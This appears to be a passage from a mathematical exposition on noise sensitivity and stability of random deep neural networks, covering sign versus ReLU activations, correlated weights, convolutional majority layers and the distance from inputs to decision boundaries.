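Applying $g$ repeatedly shows how fast the disagreement grows. Suppose one bit of a 1,000-bit input flips, so the starting fraction is 0.001. For comparison, suppose one value flips among the 150,528 pixel values in a common size of colour image, with each value treated as a bit.

| Layer | One flip in 1,000 | One flip in 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.001 | 0.0000066 |
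| 1 | 0.020 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.291 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.301 |
| 6 | 0.411 | 0.370 |
| 7 | 0.443 | 0.416 |
| 8 | 0.464 | 0.446 |

If the output is one more sign neuron, it changes with probability 0.48 for the smaller input and 0.47 for the larger one. Two unrelated inputs give different outputs with probability 0.50.

The larger input starts with a disagreement 150 times smaller, but from the second layer on, its disagreement is about what the smaller input's was one layer earlier. Near zero, each layer roughly takes the square root of $v$, which halves the logarithm of $1/v$, so an input of squared size needs only one more layer to reach a similar disagreement. One flipped bit in a trillion would lead to a disagreement of 0.41 after eight layers and 0.46 after ten.

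Each of these figures is $g$ applied to the one above it, which ignores random fluctuation around the expected number of disagreements in each layer. In a random draw with $n = 1{,}000$, the number of disagreements in the first layer has mean 20 and standard deviation 4.4. A low draw might give 11. The second layer would then have about 67 disagreements instead of 91, and the third about 167 instead of 195, so the shortfall shrinks from 45% to 14% in two layers. The chance that the flip changes no neuron in the first layer is less than two in a billion.

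Fluctuations also lower the average disagreement fraction, by about half a percent in the second layer, because $g$ is concave below one half. Once the chain has settled, Bastolla and Parisi's calculation gives the disagreement fraction a variance of about $0.42/n$, or a standard deviation of 0.02 at width 1,000.

Li and Saad (2019), in *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks*, found that the probability of larger departures from the expected path falls exponentially with width. In one example, they changed the weights instead of the input, deleting half of them at random from four-layer sign networks. The most likely overlap between the outputs before and after the deletion was about 0.05. At a width of only 64, they estimated the chance of an overlap above 0.5 at 0.055%. Their predictions agreed closely with simulations.

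### What the theorem states

Jonasson and colleagues prove a result about noise that becomes weaker as the network becomes wider. Let the noise rate $\epsilon_n$ go to zero slowly enough that the expected number of flipped bits, $n\epsilon_n$, still goes to infinity. Without that condition, there would be a lasting chance that no bit flips, and the two outputs would then agree for a trivial reason. Let $K_n$ be any sequence that grows faster than $\log(1/\epsilon_n)$. For a random network of width $n$ and depth $T_n$ with final function $h$, they prove five things:

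- If $T_n$ is at least $K_n$ and at most $e^{b_n n}$, where $b_n \to 0$ and $nb_n \to \infty$, the network is annealed noise sensitive at level $\epsilon_n$ for every $h$.
- If $h$ is odd, meaning that reversing every bit of its input reverses its output, the same holds for every depth $T_n \ge K_n$, with no upper limit.
- For every $h$ and every depth $T_n \ge K_n$, the network is quenched noise sensitive at level $\epsilon_n$.
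- For some choices of $h$, annealed sensitivity fails if the depth grows fast enough.
- If $h$ is noise stable and the depth stays bounded, the network is noise stable.

When the noise rate $\epsilon$ is fixed, $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is a constant, so any depth that grows without bound, however slowly, gives noise sensitivity in the original sense.

The proof for moderate depths follows the chain of disagreement fractions, which with overwhelming probability rises close to one half and stays there for a number of layers exponential in $n$. The two copies of the last layer are then related like a uniformly random string and a noisy copy of it, with a noise rate $\alpha$ close to 1/2. By the covariance formula for Boolean functions, no function can have a covariance above $|1-2\alpha|$ at that noise rate. The argument therefore works for any $h$, even one chosen to be as stable as possible.

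### Extreme depth

In every layer, the two copies become equal or opposite with probability at least $2^{1-n}$, and they stay that way afterwards. If the depth grows much faster than $2^n$, this almost certainly happens before the output. Suppose $h$ is even, meaning that its output stays the same when every bit of its input is reversed, as with the product of the first two bits. Then $h$ has the same value on equal or opposite strings, so the outputs before and after the noise agree, and annealed sensitivity fails.

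Quenched sensitivity still holds at this depth, but only because the network is nearly constant. Nearly all inputs lead to the same final string or its negation, so a network with an even $h$ gives nearly all inputs the same label. The draw of the weights determines which label, as in the earlier coin toss between two constant functions.

An odd $h$ gives opposite labels to the two final strings, so the network still separates the inputs into two halves. A small change to an input flips its label about half the time.

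Jonasson and colleagues cover every depth at once by comparing two chains, one started from an input and its noisy copy and the other from two independent inputs. They couple the chains so that the first never has more disagreements than the second, and the two stay together once they meet. While both are in the middle range, the slope of $g$ is below 3/4, so the expected gap between them shrinks geometrically. After about $10\log n$ layers, the chains have met with probability at least $1-1/n$.

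From that point on, an input and its noisy copy are statistically indistinguishable from two unrelated inputs. For any single network, the outputs on two independent inputs have zero covariance, so the average covariance under noise is at most $2/n$, whatever $h$ is and however deep the network. If $h$ is odd, the average output is also zero for every network, which gives the annealed result.

The exception matters in practice only for very narrow networks. Bastolla and Parisi estimated the chance of hitting one of the two absorbing states at about $2e^{-0.455n}$ per step. At width $n = 100$, hitting one would take on the order of $10^{19}$ layers.

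### How much depth is enough

The theorem requires many more layers than the disagreement actually takes to get near one half, because the proof uses only the fact that the disagreement grows by some fixed factor per layer until then. With the growth factor in the proof, the bound for going from a disagreement of 1 in 1,000 to 0.45 is about 200 layers, whereas applying $g$ repeatedly gets there in eight.

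Jonasson used the faster square-root growth in the later paper on networks with bias terms, where any depth that grows faster than $\log\log n$ is enough for noise sensitivity, up to a limit of $e^{\rho\sqrt{n}}$ for some $\rho > 0$. The part of the argument about leaving the neighbourhood of zero also works without bias terms. The double logarithm grows very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is 1.9 for a thousand bits, 2.5 for 150,528 and 3.3 for a trillion.

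### Half of the neighbours at every distance

Because the weights are random, we can also make statements about inputs that are not. Suppose two fixed inputs are neither equal nor opposite. The first layer of random weights turns the first input into a string of fair coin flips and the second into a string that differs from it in randomly placed positions. The joint distribution of these strings depends on the inputs only through the number of positions where the inputs differ. Jonasson and colleagues conclude that the covariance of the two outputs over the draw of the network goes to zero. The same reasoning extends their result to other input distributions.

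They then count neighbours. Fix an input $\omega$ and a Hamming distance $k$ between 1 and $n-1$, and let $M_k$ be the number of inputs at exactly that distance whose label differs from that of $\omega$. If $h$ is odd and the network is deep enough, then for every $\delta > 0$

$$P\left(\frac{1-\delta}{2} < \frac{M_k}{\binom{n}{k}} < \frac{1+\delta}{2}\right) \to 1.$$

In a deep random sign network, about half of the inputs at any given distance $k$ from a typical input get the other label. For $k = 1$, this means that about half of the $n$ possible single-bit flips change the output.

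The result for single flips uses the same depth condition as the main theorem, although the noise rate $\epsilon_n$ plays no other part in it. If $\epsilon_n$ goes to zero extremely slowly, the condition permits depths that grow more slowly than $\log\log n$, and a single flip then changes a vanishing share of the layer instead of spreading through it. The result is safe if $\epsilon_n$ is close to $1/n$, because the depth must then grow faster than $\log n$.

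The neighbour count implies much greater vulnerability than the general geometry of bit strings, which guarantees only that a number of chosen flips of order $\sqrt{n}$ is enough to change the output. For a sufficiently deep random sign network, one flip is typically enough, and the attacker needs little care in choosing it. In this respect the network resembles parity. It also resembles a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions, which is noise sensitive with high probability too, although sign networks are a very special family.

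### Bounded depth and the order of the limits

The same networks are noise stable if their depth stays bounded. The quickest way to see this uses the inequality $g(v) \le \sqrt{v}$, which holds for every $v$. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so with noise rate $\epsilon$ the expected disagreement is at most $\epsilon^{1/2}$ after one layer, $\epsilon^{1/4}$ after two, and

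$$\epsilon^{1/2^T}$$

after $T$ layers, for every width. The first two exponents match those for a simple majority and an electoral college in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*. For any fixed $T$, the bound goes to zero with $\epsilon$, and if $h$ is itself noise stable, so is the whole network.

The amount of noise that the network tolerates is another matter. Suppose that $h$ tolerates noise at any rate below some small $\rho$. To keep the disagreement in the last layer below that level, Jonasson and colleagues set the input noise to

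$$\epsilon = \rho^{2^T}.$$

Each extra layer squares the tolerated noise rate. With $\rho = 0.1$, the tolerated rate is 0.01 for one layer, 0.0001 for two, $10^{-8}$ for three and $10^{-1{,}048{,}576}$ for 20.

Inverting $g$ gives sharper figures, which are hardly more encouraging. Suppose that the final step is a sign neuron and that the output may change at most 10% of the time. The highest noise rates allowed are then:

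| Layers before the output neuron | Noise rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 0.00054% |
| 3 | 0.0000000071% |

With two layers and 150,528 input bits, noise at the permitted rate flips fewer than one bit on average. With three layers, an input would need about 14 billion bits for the permitted noise to flip one bit on average. At such rates, a network of realistic size passes the test mainly because the noise usually leaves the input unchanged.

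Whether the networks count as stable or sensitive therefore depends on whether $\epsilon$ or $T$ goes to its limit first. If $T$ is fixed and $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the bound $\epsilon^{1/2^T}$ on the disagreement goes to zero, so the networks are stable. If $\epsilon$ is fixed and $T$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and the bound goes to the trivial value 1. The actual disagreement goes to one half, so the networks are sensitive.

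The theorem classifies a sequence of ever wider networks as noise stable if they all have 20 layers, and as noise sensitive if depth increases with width. A particular 20-layer network belongs to sequences of both kinds, so neither label by itself predicts how it will respond to 1% noise. But the map $g$ predicts that with 20 layers, this noise changes the output almost exactly half the time.

### Networks of practical size

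Within this model, the step from infinite to practical sizes is sound because the chain's transition probabilities are exact at every width. The theorem alone does not justify this step, since it gives no width at which the limit becomes a good approximation and its depth condition is too loose to be useful.

The chain also gives a rough bound for individual networks. For random networks with 1,000 input bits, eight layers of 1,000 neurons and a final sign neuron, applying $g$ repeatedly gives an average covariance of about 0.034 between the outputs before and after 1% noise. The covariance of a single network is never negative, so at most about one network in six can have a covariance above 0.2. Most networks of this modest size are therefore already close to the limiting behaviour.

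The width of the layers can matter more than the size of the input. Li and Saad note that the relative widths of the layers affect the fluctuations of the overlap around its expected path, but not the path itself. Suppose an input of 150,528 bits feeds a first layer of only 1,000 neurons. Flipping one input bit then changes 1.6 of those neurons on average, and with probability 19% it changes none, so the network's output cannot change. Otherwise, at least 1 in 1,000 of the first layer's neurons change, and the fraction that change comes close to one half after only about eight more layers.

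## Correlated weights and convolutional layers

A fully connected sign network with independent random weights becomes noise sensitive as its depth grows. Jonasson and colleagues analyse versions with correlated weights and with convolutional layers, keeping the uniformly random bit strings as inputs, the sign activation and no bias terms. Some deep networks of both kinds are noise stable.

### Neurons that flip together

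In the correlated model, the weight from neuron $j$ in one layer to neuron $i$ in the next is

$$\theta(i,j) = \sqrt{\rho}\;\nu(j) + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\psi(i,j),$$

where $\nu(j)$ and $\psi(i,j)$ are independent standard Gaussians and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The first term is the same for every receiving neuron $i$, so the weights that two neurons give to the same input have correlation $\rho$. The weights into any single neuron are still independent, and every layer has new ones. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives the earlier random network, and setting $\rho = 1$ makes all neurons in a layer copies of one another.

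A positive $\rho$ represents the effects of training, but weights can also be correlated before training begins. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of fine-tuning, which starts from a trained network's weights. It calls the effect of such correlations on the network's response to small input changes "poorly understood".

Correlation does not change the distribution of each neuron's own weights, so if two runs differ in a fraction $v$ of one layer, a particular neuron in the next layer still flips with probability $g(v)$. At width 1,000 and 1% disagreement, the expected number of flips in the next layer is 64 for every $\rho$. But with independent weights the actual number is nearly always between 40 and 90, whereas with $\rho = 1$ all 1,000 neurons flip together with probability 6.4% and otherwise none do.

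If no neuron in a layer flips, the two runs are identical in every later layer. With $\rho = 1$, every layer is all $+1$ or all $-1$, and if the final function $h$ is odd, the network computes a single sign neuron or its negative. Noise of 1% then changes the output about 6% of the time at any depth. In a network with independent weights, eight layers and an output neuron, the same noise changes the output about 48% of the time.

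For values of $\rho$ in between, the wedge picture behind the formula for $g$ still helps. Each neuron is a point in the plane, and it flips if the point lies inside a wedge. With independent weights, the points scatter around the origin. Correlation moves the centre of the scatter to a random place shared by the whole layer. The points scatter around this centre with standard deviation 1 in each direction, while the centre itself has standard deviation $\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$, which is 1 for $\rho = 0.5$, 3 for $\rho = 0.9$ and about 10 for $\rho = 0.99$. When $v$ is small the wedges are thin, so a distant centre usually leaves all the points outside them, but occasionally it lands inside a wedge and most of the layer flips.

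This is how disagreements can die out even though their average number grows. If one bit of a 1,000-bit input flips, the expected number of flips in the first layer is 20 for every $\rho$. But the chance of no flips rises from less than two in a billion for independent weights to about 1% for $\rho = 0.5$, about one in three for $\rho = 0.9$ and 98% for $\rho = 1$.

### When correlation reverses the result

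The theorems need a condition on $h$ because most neurons in a correlated layer output the same value, the sign of the part they share. Suppose a function's input is a long string of independent bits, each $+1$ with the same probability, which is clearly above or below 1/2. The function has a sharp threshold at 1/2 if it almost always outputs the likelier bit value. Majority has this property, but an output neuron with independent Gaussian weights does not, because its positive and negative weights largely cancel.

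For the sensitivity theorem, let the noise rate $\epsilon_n$ go to zero while the expected number of flipped bits $n\epsilon_n$ goes to infinity. Suppose that $h$ is odd and has a sharp threshold at 1/2, and that for some fixed $\delta > 0$

$$\delta < \rho_n < 1 - \frac{4(\log\log n)^3}{\log n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_n \ge e^{4(\log\log n)^2}.$$

Then the network is annealed noise sensitive at level $\epsilon_n$, and therefore quenched noise sensitive too. If the depth grows fast enough, $h$ only has to be odd, but the theorem does not give the required rate.

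The stability theorem applies when the correlation is much closer to 1:

$$\rho_n > 1 - \frac{\log\log n}{18\log n}.$$

The network is then noise stable if $h$ has a sharp threshold at 1/2 or if the depth is at least $(\log n)^{1/4}$.

Both proofs compare the chance that the disagreement reaches one half with the chance that it first falls to zero. For sensitivity, Jonasson and colleagues divide the network into blocks of about $\log_2\log n$ layers, enough for repeated square roots to turn a single flip into a sizeable disagreement. Within a block, the disagreement reaches one half with probability at least $e^{-3(\log\log n)^2}$ and falls to zero with probability at most $e^{-6(\log\log n)^2}$. The second probability is far smaller, so over many blocks the disagreement almost certainly reaches one half first. The depth condition allows enough blocks for this.

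Stability holds because a small disagreement between two runs usually drops below $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ in the first layer. In each later layer, the disagreement disappears with probability at least $(\log n)^{-1/5}$ and rises back above that level with probability at most $4(\log n)^{-1/4}$. For very large $n$, it is more likely to disappear than to rise back. Once it disappears, the two runs give the same output for every choice of $h$.

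### The theorems at finite widths

With natural logarithms, the conditions come out as follows.

| Width $n$ | Sensitivity: $\rho$ must be below | Sensitivity: minimum depth | Stability: $\rho$ must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3.2 | 3.1 million | 0.984 |
| 1,000,000 | −4.2 | 950 billion | 0.989 |
| $10^{1000}$ | 0.19 | about $10^{104}$ | 0.9998 |

Since $\rho$ cannot be negative in this model, no correlation satisfies the sensitivity condition at any width from 10 to about $10^{700}$. Even if $\rho$ could be negative, a network of width one million would need nearly a trillion layers.

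The proof for the stability condition also needs enormous widths, although the condition itself looks more practical. One step requires $\frac13(\log n)^{-1/6}$ to be larger than $2(\log n)^{-1/5}$, which holds only when $\log n$ exceeds $6^{30}$, about $2 \times 10^{23}$.

As the width grows, any fixed correlation strictly between 0 and 1 eventually meets the sensitivity condition, so networks are stable in the limit only if $\rho_n$ approaches 1. But a fixed correlation of 0.99 meets the stability condition at widths up to about 3.5 million and the sensitivity condition at widths above roughly $10^{465{,}000}$, so the limiting result is a poor guide to highly correlated networks of ordinary width.

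Jonasson and colleagues call many of their bounds "far from optimal". For example, if one assumes only that $\rho$ is at least 1/2, a lower bound on one of the probabilities contains the factor $e^{-9600}$, but the model itself behaves much less extremely. With $\rho = 1/2$, the centre of the scatter is close enough to the origin in 63% of layers that the flip probability is at least 37% of $g(v)$. Small disagreements should therefore usually grow within a few layers, though no theorem gives a rate for realistic widths.

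Neither theorem covers the range of correlations between the two conditions. The 2023 paper lists as an open problem whether there is a sharp cutoff in this range, though the list has $n$ where the theorems have $\log n$. Jonasson's later work on bias terms revisits only the network with independent weights.

### Majorities of three neighbours

A convolutional layer applies one short list of weights, called a filter, at regular intervals along the previous layer. The stride is the number of positions the filter moves each time. In the simplest version that Jonasson and colleagues study, the filter has three equal weights, so every neuron outputs the majority of three adjacent bits.

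With stride 1, neighbouring filters share two of their three inputs. If the filter never extends past the ends of the string, each layer is two bits shorter than the one before, and $n$ layers reduce $2n+1$ bits to one. Here is an example with nine input bits:

```
Input     − − + − + − + + −
Layer 1     − − + − + + +
Layer 2       − − + + +
Layer 3         − + +
Layer 4           +
```

Most of the input bits are $-1$, but the output is $+1$. By the closest-pair lemma, the output is the value of the equal adjacent pair nearest to the centre. Here that pair is the $++$ on the right, whose outer bit is three places from the centre, while the outer bit of the $--$ on the left is four places away.

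To prove the lemma, consider two equal neighbouring bits. The triple centred on each bit contains both, so their shared value is the majority and one layer leaves them unchanged. A bit that differs from both its neighbours is in the minority in its triple, so the layer flips it.

Now suppose that the bits alternate around the centre until the first equal pair. The next layer flips every bit between the centre and that pair, so the bit next to the pair now matches it, and the nearest equal pair is one step closer to the centre. This repeats in every layer until the pair includes the central position, whose value then stays fixed through the remaining layers. If two pairs are equally close, they have the same value because the bits between them alternate. If the whole string alternates, the output equals the bit at either end.

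Stability follows because the nearest pair is usually very close. Let $K$ be the distance from the centre to its outer bit. In a long random string, $K = k$ with probability $3/4^k$, so the average distance is 4/3. The output depends only on the $2K+1$ central bits, and noise has to flip at least one of them to change it. Averaging over $K$ gives

$$P\big(f(\omega) \ne f(\omega^\epsilon)\big) \le 1 - \frac{3(1-\epsilon)^3}{4-(1-\epsilon)^2} \approx \frac{11}{3}\,\epsilon.$$

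At 1% noise the bound is 3.6% at any depth, which is lower than the 6% for a simple majority of many bits.

An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can nevertheless change the network's output on every input, however long, with at most two flips. The attacker sets the central bit and its right-hand neighbour to the opposite of the current output. These two bits then form the nearest pair, so the output changes.

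This network's output depends on very little of its input, which makes it an odd model of a classifier. Jonasson and colleagues therefore also arrange the bits in a circle, keep every layer at width $n$ and take the majority of the last layer as the output. Influence cannot cross a pair of equal adjacent bits, and the layers stop changing after about $\log n$ steps. Noise can change the final pattern only locally, between such pairs. These changes typically shift the final sum by an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon n}$, while the sum itself is typically of order $\sqrt{n}$, so this network is also noise stable at every depth.

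### Why stride 2 gives sensitivity

With stride 2, neighbouring filters share only one input, and a pair of equal bits no longer survives. The pair lies in only one triple, so it determines one neuron in the next layer instead of two, and that neuron alone cannot determine any neuron in the layer after it. Longer runs of equal bits lose about half their length in each layer, so no permanent walls form.

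With stride 3 the filters don't overlap, so the network is a tree of three-bit majorities. Flipping one bit in a triple changes the majority only if the other two bits differ, which happens half the time. Since any of the three bits might flip, each layer multiplies a small probability of disagreement by about 1.5. After ten layers, with 59,049 input bits, 1% noise changes the output about 26% of the time, and the rate approaches 50% with more layers.

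Overlap makes stride 2 harder to analyse, because neighbouring neurons are not independent. The proof uses an algorithm that reads input bits one at a time until it knows the output. It can often skip bits, since two equal votes settle a majority of three. A theorem in Garban and Steif's book guarantees noise sensitivity if some algorithm can find the output while the chance of reading any particular bit goes to zero. With stride 2, each input bit can influence at most two neurons in any layer, so every group of three layers gives the algorithm another chance to skip all the neurons through which that bit could affect the output.

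The proof shows that three layers multiply the chance of reading a given bit by at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{36\binom{15}{4}^2 2^{18}}.$$

The fraction is about $6 \times 10^{-14}$. This is enough for a limit theorem, but halving the bound takes about 37 trillion layers. The number of input bits roughly doubles with each layer, so the proof gives no useful estimate for any network someone could build.

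The same result holds in general for filters of $2k+1$ equal weights, with noise stability at stride 1 and noise sensitivity at any stride of at least 2. With stride 1, a run of $k+1$ equal bits forms a wall, because the filter centred on any bit in the run covers the whole run. Such runs become rare as filters grow. For 21 inputs, it takes 2,047 random bits on average to complete a run of 11. Noise of 1% would almost certainly hit some bit before the nearest wall, so the argument that gave 3.6% for three inputs establishes almost no protection here.

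Jonasson and colleagues extend the three-input results to random filters. For stride 2, they assume that majority has a fixed positive probability in each layer. They treat every three-input filter as a majority, a dictator or the negative of one of these. This is correct if all three weights have the same sign, but the weights 1, 1 and −1 give none of those functions. Independent Gaussian weights all share a sign only a quarter of the time, so the argument does not cover the usual random initialisation. For larger random filters with stride 1, Jonasson and colleagues expect stability but leave the question open.

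### Depth and the rest of the architecture

Convolution with stride 1 does not always stop small differences from growing. Practical convolutional layers apply many filters, and each filter produces its own output string, called a channel. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, studied random convolutional networks with a smooth activation, tanh. With infinitely many channels, the boundary between settings where small differences die out and settings where they grow is the same as in fully connected networks. In simulations with ten channels, the boundary lay at a weight scale of about 1.408, compared with 1.396 for a very wide fully connected network. Beyond the boundary, a change to one pixel spreads outwards at a steady speed.

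Correlation can also have the opposite effect. In random ReLU networks with independent weights, the responses to any two inputs become more alike with depth. Singh and Sreejith (2021), in *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights*, introduced slight negative correlations among the weights into the same neuron, and for some weight scales small differences between inputs then grew. At their width of 2,048, the correlation between any two of these weights was only about −1/2,000, but together the correlations cut the variance of the sum of a neuron's weights by a factor of 101. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a layer's outputs have a positive average whatever the input. This shared average makes the next layer's responses more alike, and weights that nearly sum to zero cancel most of its effect.

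Any theorem that deep networks are noise sensitive therefore has to specify how the neurons are connected and how their weights depend on one another, even for sign networks with uniformly random bits. The dependence between neurons also matters when testing whether a trained network resembles a random one. In the correlated model, each neuron taken alone has the same weight distribution as a neuron with independent random weights, so a histogram of its weights would not show the correlation. Testing whether neurons' flips tend to coincide would require comparing the weights of different neurons.

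## Sign activation compared with ReLU

All the theorems so far are about networks with the sign activation, which is rare in practice. Replacing it with ReLU, while keeping random Gaussian weights, Boolean inputs and no bias terms, shows how much of the fragility comes from the sign function.

### Two maps for the overlap

ReLU layers output real numbers, so the disagreement fraction no longer describes how two runs of a network differ. The overlap $t$ still does. It is the normalised inner product of two layers, which for bit strings equals $1-2v$. As before, a wide layer with sign activations changes it to

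$$S(t) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin t.$$

For ReLU, practitioners usually draw each weight with variance $2/n$, known as He initialisation, which keeps the average squared output the same from layer to layer. The next overlap is then

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\sqrt{1-t^2} + (\pi - \arccos t)\,t\Big].$$

This is the arc-cosine formula. Both maps send 1 to 1, because identical inputs stay identical. They differ in their slopes, which are

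$$S'(t) = \frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{1-t^2}}, \qquad R'(t) = 1 - \frac{\arccos t}{\pi}.$$

At $t=1$, the slope of $S$ is infinite and the slope of $R$ is 1. If two inputs fall short of perfect overlap by a small amount $\delta$, one sign layer increases the shortfall to about $0.90\sqrt{\delta}$, while one ReLU layer reduces it slightly, to about $\delta - 0.30\,\delta^{3/2}$.

When a tiny change in the input pushes a neuron's weighted sum across zero, a sign neuron's output changes by 2. A ReLU neuron's output never changes by more than its weighted sum does, so it changes only slightly. About half of the ReLU neurons pass a small difference on unchanged and the other half block it, and the factor of 2 in the weight variance makes up for the blocked half.

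### One flipped bit in a thousand

Suppose one bit of a 1,000-bit input flips, so that $t = 0.998$. Applying each map repeatedly and ending with a sign neuron gives the chance that the output changes. The last column shows how often a random ReLU network gives two unrelated inputs different labels. For sign networks, this is always 50%.

| Hidden layers | Sign, one flip | ReLU, one flip | ReLU, unrelated inputs |
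|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 2.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.0% | 34% |
| 4 | 36% | 2.0% | 26% |
| 8 | 48% | 1.9% | 19% |

After eight hidden layers, flipping one input bit changes a sign network's output 48% of the time and a ReLU network's output 1.9% of the time. Noise of 1% changes the ReLU network's output 5.4% of the time, slightly less than the 6.4% for a single neuron.

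Most of the gap between the activations remains after correcting for how unevenly random ReLU networks assign labels. These networks drift towards giving every input the same label (last column), and a constant function is trivially stable. If the output neuron subtracts the average of its weighted sum over all inputs, the two labels become about equally common. In the limit of infinite width, one flip then changes the output 4.7% of the time after eight layers, and 1% noise changes it 13% of the time.

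The corrected ReLU network becomes more sensitive with depth, but slowly. Its sensitivity grows because unrelated inputs also become more alike, so the original difference becomes a larger part of what still separates them. Flipping one bit in 1,000 changes the output about 20% of the time after 100 layers. A single flip among $n$ bits matters only once the depth is of order $\sqrt{n}$, compared with $\log\log n$ for sign networks.

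### How far random ReLU networks are from another label

*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) proves results about flipping chosen or random input bits in ReLU networks. The networks take strings of $n$ bits, have Gaussian weights and biases, and output the sign of a final weighted sum $\phi(x)$.

The proofs treat the network as a Gaussian process, which means they assume that the weighted sums for any two inputs are jointly Gaussian in every layer and that different neurons in a layer are independent. This is exact for the first layer, but for later layers it holds only as the hidden widths go to infinity. The theorems therefore take the hidden widths to infinity before letting $n$ grow, whereas the Markov chain for sign networks is exact at every width.

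Under this assumption, the final sums for two inputs have a correlation $F(t)$ that depends only on the inputs' overlap $t$. The slope $F'(1)$ determines how quickly the correlation falls as the inputs begin to differ. For ReLU, this slope is at most 1, whatever the variances of the weights and biases.

The first theorem counts strings. Let $z$ be the size of $\phi(x)$ relative to its standard deviation. The number of strings at Hamming distance $h$ from $x$ is roughly $e^{h\ln(n/h)}$, and each has the other label with probability roughly $e^{-z^2n/(8F'(1)h)}$. The product of the two is tiny for small $h$ and becomes enormous once $h$ passes

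$$\frac{z}{2\sqrt{F'(1)}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln n}}.$$

Averaging over $z$ gives the typical distance to the nearest string with a different label:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi F'(1)}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln n}}.$$

Because $F'(1)$ is at most 1 for ReLU, this distance is at least $\sqrt{n/(2\pi\ln n)}$, which is about 4.8 flips for 1,000 bits and 13 flips, or 0.13% of the input, for 10,000. Majority on 10,000 bits needs about 40 flips, so a random ReLU network is easier to attack. The formula gives a single neuron with Gaussian weights, which has $F(t) = t$, the same distance as a deep ReLU network without bias terms, so to leading order depth does not bring the boundary closer.

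The second theorem is about flipping randomly chosen bits one at a time, without repeats, until the label changes. The average number of flips is at least a constant times $n$. The theorem does not give the constant, but a rough argument suggests 1/4. Each flip changes $\phi$ by a random amount whose variance is $4F'(1)/n$ times the variance of $\phi$, so after about $n/4$ flips the accumulated change is as large as $\phi$. For a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions, changing the label takes one chosen flip or two random flips on average.

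De Palma and colleagues checked both results on random networks with two hidden layers, each as wide as the input, and no bias terms. They searched for the nearest string with the other label by repeatedly flipping the bit that moved the output furthest towards zero. This greedy search found distances similar to those from an exhaustive search for inputs of 50, 100 and 150 bits. With 1,000 random networks at each input size, the distances followed $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ from about 100 bits upwards. The measured factor was 0.405, compared with a predicted 0.399. It took about $0.33n$ random flips to change the label.

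They then trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of images, after converting each of the 784 pixels to one bit. The networks classified 98.8% of test images correctly. For random bit strings, the average number of bit flips needed to change the label was still close to the 4.33 that the theory predicts for untrained networks. The average was higher for real digits. In a related run with 20 networks, correctly classified test digits needed 10.47 flips on average and misclassified ones needed 2.30.

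So training moved the boundary farther from the digits but left its distance from random strings about the same. Even for the digits, the distance is still small, at ten well-chosen pixels out of 784. De Palma and colleagues also conclude that the scaling with $n$ survives training, but this is hard to establish from images of a single size.

### Whether the theorems extend to sign networks

De Palma and colleagues say that their theorems hold for any activation, with only the constants changing, but their proofs do not cover sign. The proofs use a finite $F'(1)$, which a tanh network has, although it can grow exponentially with depth. In a sign network with even one hidden layer, $F'(1)$ is infinite, and putting an infinite slope into the distance formula gives zero. If the theorems did extend to sign, random sign networks of any fixed depth would have the same $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ distance,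 up to a constant.

Repeating their count with the correct behaviour near $t=1$ gives a different power of $n$. With $L$ hidden sign layers, a small shortfall $\delta$ in the input overlap becomes a shortfall of order $\delta^{1/2^L}$. The number of strings then balances the probability at a distance of about

$$n^{1/(2^L+1)},$$

ignoring logarithms. This is $n^{1/3}$ for one hidden layer, $n^{1/5}$ for two and $n^{1/9}$ for three. The claim about the nearest string is therefore wrong for sign networks, and the error grows with depth.

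The claim about random flips still holds for sign networks, with a change to the proof. The original proof bounds the fourth power of the changes in $\phi$ to show that $\phi$ changes continuously along the sequence of flips when $n$ is large. That bound is too weak for sign networks, but a higher power works at any fixed depth. The average number of random flips is therefore still proportional to $n$, which agrees with the theorem of Jonasson and colleagues that sign networks of bounded depth are noise stable. The constant of proportionality shrinks extremely fast as layers are added.

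Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same contrast in the shape of the decision boundary. They studied infinitely wide random networks whose inputs lie on a sphere of dimension $d$. With ReLU, the boundary is an ordinary surface of dimension $d-1$, and its expected size does not change with depth. With a step activation, which outputs 0 or 1 and has the same kind of jump as sign, the boundary is a fractal. Their formula gives it dimension $d - 2^{-L}$ after $L$ hidden layers, so with eight layers its dimension is within 0.004 of the sphere's.

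Di Lillo and colleagues report that ReLU networks also have fractal boundaries after training in the "lazy" regime, where a very wide network's weights barely move, but they leave the details to later work. A likely reason is that training in this regime depends on the derivative of the activation, which for ReLU is a step function. Training may therefore remove the smooth geometry of a random ReLU network.

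### Ordered and chaotic networks

The slope at $t=1$ was already central to an older theory of random networks. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, considered general activations $\phi$, weights with variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ and bias terms with variance $\sigma_b^2$. They found that the length of an input settles quickly, often within four layers. After that, the slope of the overlap map at 1 is

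$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,Z)^2\big],$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian and $q^*$ is the mean squared weighted sum once the length has settled. If $\chi_1$ is below 1, nearby inputs become more alike with each layer, and the network is in the ordered phase. If $\chi_1$ is above 1, they separate, and the network is in the chaotic phase. The boundary $\chi_1 = 1$ is often called the edge of chaos.

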